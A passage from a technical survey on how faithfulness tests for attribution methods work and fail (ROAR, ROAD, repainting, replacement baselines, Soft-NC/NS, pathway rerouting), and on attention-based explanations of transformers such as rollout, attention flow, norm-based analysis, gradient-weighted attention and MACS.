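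However, ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the explanation, which matters when the input contains redundant evidence. For example, the film-review classifier reads only the rating "7 / 10", so an attribution that highlights the rating is correct. But a network retrained on reviews without ratings would learn to use words such as "superb". Its accuracy would barely fall, so the correct attribution would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold until a whole set of redundant features is gone, and they therefore test several levels of removal.

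The retrained network can also learn to use the holes left by removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can then answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution fails the test.

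Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, $x'$ the damaged image and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side largely determines how accurate the retrained network can be, but the test should measure only $I(x'; C \mid M)$, the class information in the pixel values. $I(M; C)$ is the class information in the shape of the removed region, and the final term can offset it. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, however, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the final term falls to zero and nothing offsets $I(M; C)$. Rong and colleagues measured the size of this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared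 with 85% for one given the full images.

### Making the damage harder to detect

Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the tester solves the equations for all of them together.

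Changing what replaced the removed input had a large effect on eight attribution methods. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two tests order the methods identically and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most- and least-relevant-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most- and least-relevant-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
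| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The way removed pixels are filled in can change a method's rank. With retraining and a fixed fill colour, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image ranked last of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but best when the least relevant were removed first. When the pixels were filled in by interpolation, it ranked best in both tests. With interpolation, retraining also made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

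ROAD scores still depend on the geometry of a map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed finished attribution maps with a Gaussian filter or max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Yet both improved the average ROAD result in most comparisons. Smoothness can therefore improve a map's ROAD result, whereas Wang and Wang's experiment favoured scattered pixels. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, which neighbouring words do not, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images.

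### Training the model to accept masks

For text, a developer can prepare the model for missing words instead of trying to hide their removal. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes masked fine-tuning, in which a language model learns its task from both intact text and text with masked words. Masked inputs then belong to the training distribution, so the tester can explain and evaluate the same model without training another.

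The evidence for this comes from inputs with every word masked. With no words to use, a model that can handle masks should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse, which clearly suggests that the masks themselves were distorting their output. Models that had seen masked text during fine-tuning did not have this problem. Including masked text in fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on intact text, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training on masked text alone gave lower accuracy and was often unstable.

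Masked fine-tuning addresses the out-of-distribution objection more directly than ROAR does, but it requires control over the model's training. Someone who uses it to explain an existing model would be testing a modified version of that model. The two versions may rely on different words, because masking often removes the strongest evidence during fine-tuning, which encourages the model to learn several alternatives.

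### Repainting the image

Image generators can also avoid holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the regions that an attribution ranks highest, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt. If the classifier's top two classes are "dog" and "cat", the generator paints a cat into the regions that supposedly identified the dog. The attribution gets credit only if the classifier then predicts "cat". It gets none if the classifier predicts "jigsaw puzzle", a typical prediction when an image has holes.

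The test repaints between 10% and 50% of the image, because the generator often just adds another object when it has more space. The test also includes only images whose second-choice class Stable Diffusion can draw. When the answer changes as intended, the credit is a weight between 0 and 1. The tester calculates it by explaining the second class on the repainted image and measuring how much of the new map's top region lies in the repainted area or was already relevant to that class.

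Cohen and colleagues ran the test on three convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Deleting pixels often failed to separate real attributions from random ones on all four models, and filling with the mean failed on the convolutional networks. Repainting separated them and widened the gaps between the methods' scores. It also changed the top-scoring method on the convolutional networks from SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from unnatural damage to the images, which fits Wang and Wang's finding.

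It is less clear whether the new ranking measures faithfulness. Stable Diffusion has trouble filling isolated pixels, so the test reduces every map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but compact regions may still be easier to fill. The weight also depends on the attribution method being evaluated. A method that returned the same map for every image would always receive a weight of 1, although it would score only if the prediction changed. Cohen and colleagues also report closer agreement with human preferences, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Qiu and colleagues had already objected to repainting in general, because an image that looks natural to people can still fall outside the distribution the classifier learned. They prefer to keep the damaged images and multiply each output by an estimate of how familiar the image is, so that confident outputs on unfamiliar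 images count for less.

### No replacement is neutral

Even a model that copes well with damage receives something in place of the missing part. The choice affects the result in the simplest possible model, a weighted sum $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $b$ lowers the output by

$$w_i (x_i - b).$$

Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.6, and another has weight 2 and brightness 0.8. Painting them black ($b = 0$) lowers the output by 1.8 and 1.6 respectively, so the first pixel should rank higher. Painting them mid-grey ($b = 0.5$) lowers it by 0.3 and 0.6, so the second should. The ranking changes only because the replacement value does, since the model is the same in both cases and unfamiliar inputs don't cause it to make errors.

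In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, the methods that score best on deletion tests depend on how the tester replaces the input. If the tester replaces pixels with zero, the best methods are Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which estimates importance from random masks. If the tester adds uniform noise instead, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The effect of zeroing a pixel depends on both its weight and its value, while the effect of added noise depends only on the weight, so choosing a replacement also means choosing a definition of importance.

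The usual replacements each leave something behind or introduce something new.

| Replacement | What the model still receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black or zeros | A dark region | Removes nothing from pixels that are already black |
| Grey or the dataset's mean colour | A flat region with visible edges | Reveals the shape of the mask |
| The region's own mean colour | Its approximate colour | Hides little when regions are small |
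| Blur | Large shapes and colours | Leaves evidence in place |
| A marker for an unknown or masked word | A token with no specific meaning | Unfamiliar after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Outright deletion | A shorter input | Changes the context of what remains |

The experiments in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) confirm that filling a region with its own mean colour is a weak way to remove it. Doing so changed an image classifier's prediction less than using a single solid colour did, whichever solid colour the researchers chose, and the difference grew as they cut the image into more pieces.

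Picard and colleagues found that replacements removing more information also pushed images further out of distribution. Most replacements were also not neutral, since the classifier still confidently predicted particular classes when they filled the entire image. The researchers therefore generate an artificial image for each network that keeps the activations in its next-to-last layer close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but the replacement then differs between networks.

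The same work compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the choice of replacement, for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because a method did well if it moved the image back towards the training distribution in few steps. The insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of replacement content, and 80% of the score accumulated while the image was still far out of distribution. Least-relevant-first removal passes through the same images in reverse, so the concern also applies to one of the two curves used to calculate the area between them.

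Blücher and colleagues revived that combined measure because it cancels the damage that a replacement does equally to both curves. It may also help with scattered maps, since the gap between the curves stays the same if isolated holes lower both by the same amount. The cancellation fails when the replacement affects the two runs differently, or when it changes which parts count as important, as it did for the two pixels above. Picard and colleagues used more attribution methods and a wider choice of replacements, and found that the combined ranking still varied. The combined measure is therefore a better default than either curve alone, but results from a single replacement remain fragile.

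### Deleting tokens from a transformer

A transformer accepts inputs of different lengths, so the tester can delete a token without replacing it, whereas a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) evaluates text explanations by deleting words this way. The tester can also delete patches from a vision transformer's input, provided that each remaining patch keeps its original position encoding. Picard and colleagues cite a finding by Jain and colleagues that removal is somewhat better defined for vision transformers because the patch is a natural unit of their input.

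Dropping a patch removes its key and value as well as its colours, whereas a patch replaced with grey still receives attention and passes a value vector to other tokens. If a token in the first block gives three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, because the softmax makes them sum to one again. Dropping whole patches also rules out masks that leave part of a patch visible.

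Deleting input can still make the test unreliable. A classifier trained on images of 196 patches may never have seen one with 20, so a shortened input can also be out of distribution. Even a retrained model could infer the shape of the mask from the positions of the remaining patches. In text, deletion can create new evidence. Removing "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which fluently expresses the opposite opinion. Replacing "not" with a marker at least signals to the model that a word is missing.

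### Removing unequal amounts

Tests that follow a ranking remove the same number of parts at each step for every method, but some newer tests for language models do not. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed two such tests, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which are softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They use the scores themselves as probabilities, so they can evaluate the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

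Each token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the tester keeps the token with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its vector to zero. For Soft-NC, the tester removes it with probability $s_i$. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ be the resulting distances between the original and new probabilities of the next word, and $D_0$ the distance when every vector is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

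Higher values are better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these measures favour methods that give words high scores on average. Such a method keeps more words in the Soft-NS test, so the output stays closer to the original, and removes more in the Soft-NC test, so the output tends to move further away. For example, a method that gives every word a score of 1 keeps the whole text for Soft-NS and removes all of it for Soft-NC. It gets 1 on both measures without distinguishing any word from any other.

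Huang and Chan correct this by choosing a target share $\pi$ of words to keep and raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$ that produces this average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, the squares of those numbers. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first method keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.34. With $\pi = 0.335$, the correction squares the first method's scores and leaves the second's unchanged, so both methods get the same results. After the correction, a method that gave every word 0.99 would keep each word with probability $\pi$, which is the same as deleting words at random.

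The tester repeats this for many values of $\pi$ and reports the area under the resulting curve. The correction equalises the expected number of words but not their information content, so the test can still remove a rare name under one method and a comma under another. The correction also discards the overall level of the scores, which is meant to be meaningful in some methods.

### The same output from a different computation

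Removing tokens changes the attention weights among those that remain, so a transformer processes even the intact part of the input differently. Huang and Chan therefore run their test in two ways. In one, the model recalculates its attention after the tokens are removed. In the other, they fix the attention weights at their original values, so the output changes mainly because content is missing. The fixed version is closer to what an attribution method measures if it treats attention weights as constants.

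Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show how far the two computations can diverge. They first searched for maps that maximise the insertion score directly, adjusting a nested set of masks until the visible part of the image produced the highest possible output for the class. On ImageNet, these maps scored 0.729 for the convolutional network VGG-16, compared with 0.487 for the best established method, and 0.849 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.566.

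To test whether the network was still using its original evidence, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels, the separate feature detectors within a layer. For each intact image, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most lowered the class probability, until that probability had fallen by half. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off. Established methods kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion scores. The optimised maps kept 79% on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50, so most of their success came through features that mattered little to the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off an equal number of random channels made almost no difference to any method.

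Even when it started from all-black images, the search induced the requested class for 99.5% of targets on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. Testing both insertion and deletion would not have exposed the optimised maps here, even though their deletion scores were poor. On VGG-16, their insertion score minus their deletion score is 0.544, still well above the 0.386 of the best established method.

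Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any step of the search that would move the network's internal activations away from their values on the intact image. On DeiT-Small, this reduced the success rate on black images from 99.5% to 0.1% and the insertion score from 0.844 to 0.609.

These results are more a warning about optimising for the test than evidence against existing methods, whose maps did not show the same behaviour on convolutional networks. The diagnosis is less certain for transformers. When Zhang and McMillan hid important patches on DeiT-Small instead of switching off channels, the optimised maps kept 45% of their score. AttnLRP, a whole-network method not tuned to the test, kept 47%, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish rerouting from an ordinary explanation on that model. They also note that more natural replacements, such as ROAD's, might limit rerouting, but they did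 not test this.

### Settings that favour a method

With so many defensible choices, a researcher can search for the ones that make a preferred method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, comparing LRP, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient. They allowed only settings common in published work, which gave 18 combinations: three sizes of removed region, three replacements, and scores with or without normalisation.

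On the handwritten digits of MNIST, changing only the replacement for the removed input changed which method scored best. With uniform noise, the gradient had the best score, 20.23, and LRP the worst, 25.19 (lower is better). With blur, LRP had the best score, 19.31, and the gradient came second with 22.96. On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods score best. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed ahead whichever method they tried to favour, but its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5, and the test used only 100 images.

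They suggest ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This prevents any single setting from determining the result, but the computation grows quickly and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. Adding several similar replacements to the list could also skew the average.

A fair comparison therefore requires recording the settings before anyone sees the scores. The test settings include the model, the output and class to explain, the size of the removed unit, the replacements, both removal orders, the number of steps and the stopping point. For a transformer, the plan should also specify whether the tester drops or replaces tokens and whether attention can change. Soft tests need a common retention rate.

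Attribution methods have settings too, and researchers neglect these more easily. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split several methods that explain a model by masking regions of an image into their components, and tested over 300 combinations. With 400 random masks per image, four formulas for turning outputs into scores achieved between 22.3% and 24.1% on the area between the curves. One of these formulas, LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs, scored only 6.8% with 50 masks. If a paper used 400 masks for its own method and 50 for a rival, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the number of masks.

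Resolution and smoothing need the same care, because the tests respond strongly to scattered or blurred maps. For a vision transformer, the tester can sum each method's scores within each patch and remove whole patches. A random ranking of patches is then a useful control, because removing patches in random order does the same kind of damage as removing them in the order given by the real attributions. A random ranking of single pixels would look much stronger than it should.

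## Explanations built from attention weights

The explanations of a transformer that need the least extra computation reuse numbers the model has already produced. To make a raw-attention map, a researcher averages the attention weights of one layer, usually the last, over the heads and takes the row for the classification token. Entry $j$ of that row is the score of token $j$.

In the last layer, position $j$ holds content from other tokens as well as token $j$, because the earlier layers have mixed them. Abnar and Zuidema studied this mixing in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared the classification token's attention with leave-one-out scores on 2,000 sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between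 −0.11 and 0.29 in the five later layers. Above the third layer, the attention weights in their examples were almost uniform.

### Rollout and flow

Rollout traces attention back to the input through all the layers. For each layer $\ell$ it averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, and then it multiplies the results together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

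The identity matrix represents the residual path. If the value and output matrices left their input unchanged, attention and the residual path together would turn the tokens $x$ into $x + Ax = (A + I)x$. Halving $A + I$ makes each row sum to one again.

Consider a two-layer model with three tokens: the classification token, "superb" and "film". In the first layer, all three tokens attend to them in that order with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Averaging with the identity gives

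$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, the classification token attends to the three tokens with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 after averaging. Its row of the rollout is therefore

$$(0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)\,\hat A^{(1)} = (0.40,\ 0.35,\ 0.25).$$

Raw attention in the last layer gives "film" 0.6 and "superb" 0.2. Rollout reverses the order. Its score for "superb" is the sum of three paths: 0.18 through the classification token's own position, 0.08 through the position of "superb" and 0.09 through the position of "film". The last path exists because attention in the first layer moved content from "superb" to the position of "film".

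Attention flow treats the same averaged weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from the classification token to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, rather than the product of its weights. For "superb" the three paths carry 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.7, and for "film" the total is 0.5. The method calculates each input token's score separately using the full capacities, so the scores do not sum to one. In larger networks paths share links, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema put the computation required for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens at the order of $Ln^2$ for rollout and $L^2n^4$ for flow, which is why later comparisons often leave flow out.

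By the sixth layer, the correlation with the leave-one-out scores reached 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Both were far better than raw attention in the same layer, but hardly better than raw attention in the first layer. The gain nearly disappeared on a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where none of the three methods had an average correlation with input gradients above 0.14.

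### What the weights leave out

There are several separate objections to these methods, and a repair can answer one of them while leaving the others standing.

Attention weights say nothing about the value vectors they multiply, so they can rank a comma above "superb" even when the comma contributes less.

The weights are also never negative, so a high score can mark evidence for a prediction or evidence against it. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the singular subject "article" is followed by the plural noun "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, and rollout and flow each gave relatively high scores to both nouns, although "systems" should favour a plural verb. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout adds up contributions that should have cancelled out.

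Nor does the class $c$ appear anywhere in the formula for rollout, which makes the method class-agnostic by construction.

Rollout also leaves out the MLP and the normalisation. Both work on each token separately, so neither can carry information from one token to another, but either can change how much of a token's content survives. If an MLP cancels most of what attention brought to a position, rollout still passes on the full share.

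The last objection is that rollout assigns half of every update to the residual path, which can supply much more. If the incoming vector has length 20 and attention adds a vector of length 2, the residual path supplies 91% of the result, measured by length. The error compounds across blocks. Over 12 blocks, the path that follows only residual connections keeps $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, of its weight under rollout's assumption, but 32% if the residual share is 91% in each block.

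In language models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens collect more attention. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will both score these tokens too highly as a result. If three tokens pass through two layers, and each spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it, rollout for the third token gives 0.32 to the first token, 0.24 to the second and 0.44 to the third itself. The first token scores higher than the second only because of its position. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token.

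### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had argued about attention before most of them worked with transformers. The models in the best-known exchange had a single attention layer, usually on top of a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces a vector that represents each word in context. The attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer classifies the result.

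Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. They first compared attention with leave-one-out scores and with gradients computed while holding the attention weights fixed. The average rank correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the recurrent network mixed information from different words before the attention layer.

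Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models while leaving everything else alone. Shuffling the weights at random 100 times often barely changed the output, even when the original attention had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The search often found weights that were nearly as different from the originals as mathematically possible. The task of finding diabetes in hospital records was an exception. A few telling words seem to decide the positive cases, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

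Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this evidence is limited because gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, many irrelevant words may lower the correlation, and a prediction may have more than one plausible explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not whether they rank the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and recorded whether the predicted class changed. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights reflect importance. However, in at least 84% of documents in each of four datasets, neither removal changed their main model's decision.

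They therefore removed vectors in ranked order until the decision changed. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention ranking needed fewer removals than the random one but often more than the gradient ranking. In every model with a context-mixing layer, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone. In models without such a layer, attention performed about as well as the gradient or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders.

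Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters learned jointly with all the others, whereas Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text. There may be no single model that would produce all those alternatives. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, since an average film review has about 179 words and the output is one number. In their view, attention provides an explanation, but not the only one.

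Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. The simplest replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01, so attention adds little there and there is little reason to expect it to explain much. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies with the starting point alone. It was stable on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied so much on the negative diabetes cases that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.

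For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processes each word without context, and imposed a fixed set of attention weights on it. Some of those weights came from their fourth test, in which they trained a complete adversary model to match the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores.

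| Source of the imposed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention guided the simple model better than weights the simple model learned itself, so the original attention cannot be arbitrary. The adversary's attention was a much worse guide, except on the anaemia task. But a weight can be useful to a second model even if it doesn't reflect what the first one relied on, so this test is better evidence that attention finds informative words than that it is faithful.

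The adversary's results support both sides. A coherent model can attend differently and predict equally well. On IMDb, one version scored 0.906, slightly above the original, with clearly different attention. But attention can vary much less freely than changing the weights text by text had suggested. How easily such models can be found also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention for question answering and natural language inference.

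The positions are therefore closer than the titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and that this is a reason for caution when looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention as a plausible explanation and a partial view of the model.

The problem of alternative weights carries over to transformers. A head in the base-size ViT averages 197 value vectors, each with 64 entries. Keeping the average fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on a token's 197 weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. The weights can therefore vary in at least 132 independent directions without changing the head's output for that token. As in Jain and Wallace's search, the trained query and key matrices might never produce these alternatives. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) treats this ambiguity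 as a threat to the faithfulness of any explanation based on the weights. It looks instead for groups of attention matrices that give nearly the same prediction within a group and different predictions across groups.

### Measuring what each token adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, repair the omission of the value vectors directly. Their norm-based analysis replaces the weight with the length of the vector that token $j$ actually adds to token $i$:

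$$A_{ij} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues compared BERT's attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that, for separator tokens, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. Large weights therefore tended to multiply short vectors, and the resulting contributions were small. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has no useful information to collect.

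The same pattern was weaker for the classification token (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), and almost absent for other tokens (−0.06). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through the value vectors, which a map of attention weights cannot show. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths also gave more accurate matches between source and target words than the weights did.

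A vector's length still does not show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction, or which class it affects. If two tokens add vectors of length 2 in opposite directions, the vectors cancel, but each token still scores 2. The analysis also covers only the attention sublayer, so it does not show whether the rest of the network uses a long vector or discards it.

### Weighting attention by the gradient

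The gradient supplies the missing direction. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the class score $f_c$ with respect to the attention result $\mathrm{Attn}_i$. Token $j$ enters that result through head $h$ as $A_{ij}^h W_O^h v_j^h$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}^h} = g_i \cdot W_O^h v_j^h, \qquad A_{ij}^h\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}^h} = g_i \cdot \big(A_{ij}^h W_O^h v_j^h\big).$$

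The bracket contains the vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measure. Multiplying attention by its gradient measures how far that vector points in the direction that raises the score of class $c$. In the example with three tokens, suppose the gradient for "superb" in the last layer is 5 and the gradient for "film" is −1. The weights of 0.2 and 0.6 then become 1.0 and −0.6, so "superb" counts as evidence for the class and "film" as evidence against it.

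Serrano and Smith's best ranking used this kind of product for a single attention layer. Chefer and colleagues built it into a method for whole transformers. For each head, their first method takes the gradient $\nabla A^h$ of the class score with respect to the attention map, and a second map $P^h$ of the same size. The entries of $P^h$ are the relevance that a form of LRP assigns to each attention weight after starting with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class. The method multiplies the two maps entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, averages over the $H$ heads and adds the identity:

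$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A^h \odot P^h\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)} \bar A^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar A^{(1)}.$$

The superscript plus means that negative values are removed. As in rollout, the scores are the classification token's row of the final matrix, excluding the token's entry for itself.

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP and used the attention map itself in place of the relevance map. Starting from $R = I$, the method updates $R$ once per layer, from the input upwards:

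$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R.$$

Each update is a multiplication by $I + \bar A$, so for an ordinary classifier the two methods differ only in what multiplies the gradient. The later method is much simpler to implement because it requires access only to the attention modules, whereas LRP requires special code for every layer of the network. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary because the two methods scored within about a point of each other in perturbation tests on ViT.

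The later version also covers models that process text and images in separate streams. It keeps one map for each stream and one for each direction between them. The maps between streams start at zero because the streams have not yet exchanged any information. When the text attends to the image, the method first rescales the mixing recorded in each stream's own map, so that a token's own content and the content from other tokens count equally. It then multiplies the new weighted attention by both rescaled maps and adds the result to the text-to-image map.

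### What the gradient adds and what stays hidden

The formula for the gradient shows which information reaches the explanation and which does not.

| Part of the network | What enters at a given layer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors and output matrix | Their effect on the class score, through $W_O v_j$ | Negative effects, which the method sets to zero |
| MLPs and normalisation after this attention step | Their slopes at the current input, through $g_i$ | Their behaviour further away from this input |
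| MLPs and normalisation before it | The value vectors they helped to produce | Which input tokens deserve credit for those vectors |
| Queries and keys of this layer | The finished attention weights | Each token's influence on those weights |
| Queries and keys of later layers | Their slopes, through $g_i$ | Larger changes in attention |
| Residual path | Its effect on the gradient | Its actual share, which the identity matrix replaces |

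The third row shows the main difference from a whole-network method. The attention-based method uses the gradient to describe in detail how an attention step affects the output, but it relies on multiplying attention maps, as rollout does, to describe how the input reaches that step. If an early MLP erases a word's content from its position, the product of these maps does not directly reflect the erasure.

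Removing negative values before averaging can also overstate a token's contribution. If one head contributes 3 through a token and another contributes −3, their net effect is zero, but the method averages 3 and 0 and reports 1.5. The method therefore resolves the objection about class but only half of the objection about sign. It no longer presents opposing evidence within a head as support, but it cannot show that evidence or let it cancel support elsewhere.

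The product of layers is also not a decomposition of the output. With two layers it expands to

$$(I + \bar A^{(2)})(I + \bar A^{(1)}) = I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}.$$

Doubling the scores of all classes leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles every gradient, so the single-layer terms double and the last term quadruples. This can change the ranking of the tokens. The token scores from these methods are therefore useful mainly for ordering the tokens, not as shares of the output.

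### Newer versions for language models

Efficiency matters more when a model generates text, because each new token is a separate output to explain. Two recent methods adapt attention-based explanations to this setting, one without gradients and one with them.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, argue that rollout adds up too many weak paths in deep models and long texts, which blurs its maps. Their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) looks instead for input tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. It uses only the attention from the position that is about to produce the next token, and it shares any attention to previously generated tokens equally among the input tokens. For each input token $i$ and layer $\ell$ it takes the largest resulting weight from any head, $m_i^{(\ell)}$, and multiplies across the layers:

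$$C_i = \prod_{\ell} \big(\alpha\, m_i^{(\ell)} + 1 - \alpha\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

The constant $1 - \alpha$ prevents one layer with no attention from reducing the whole score to zero. Finally, MACS converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average.

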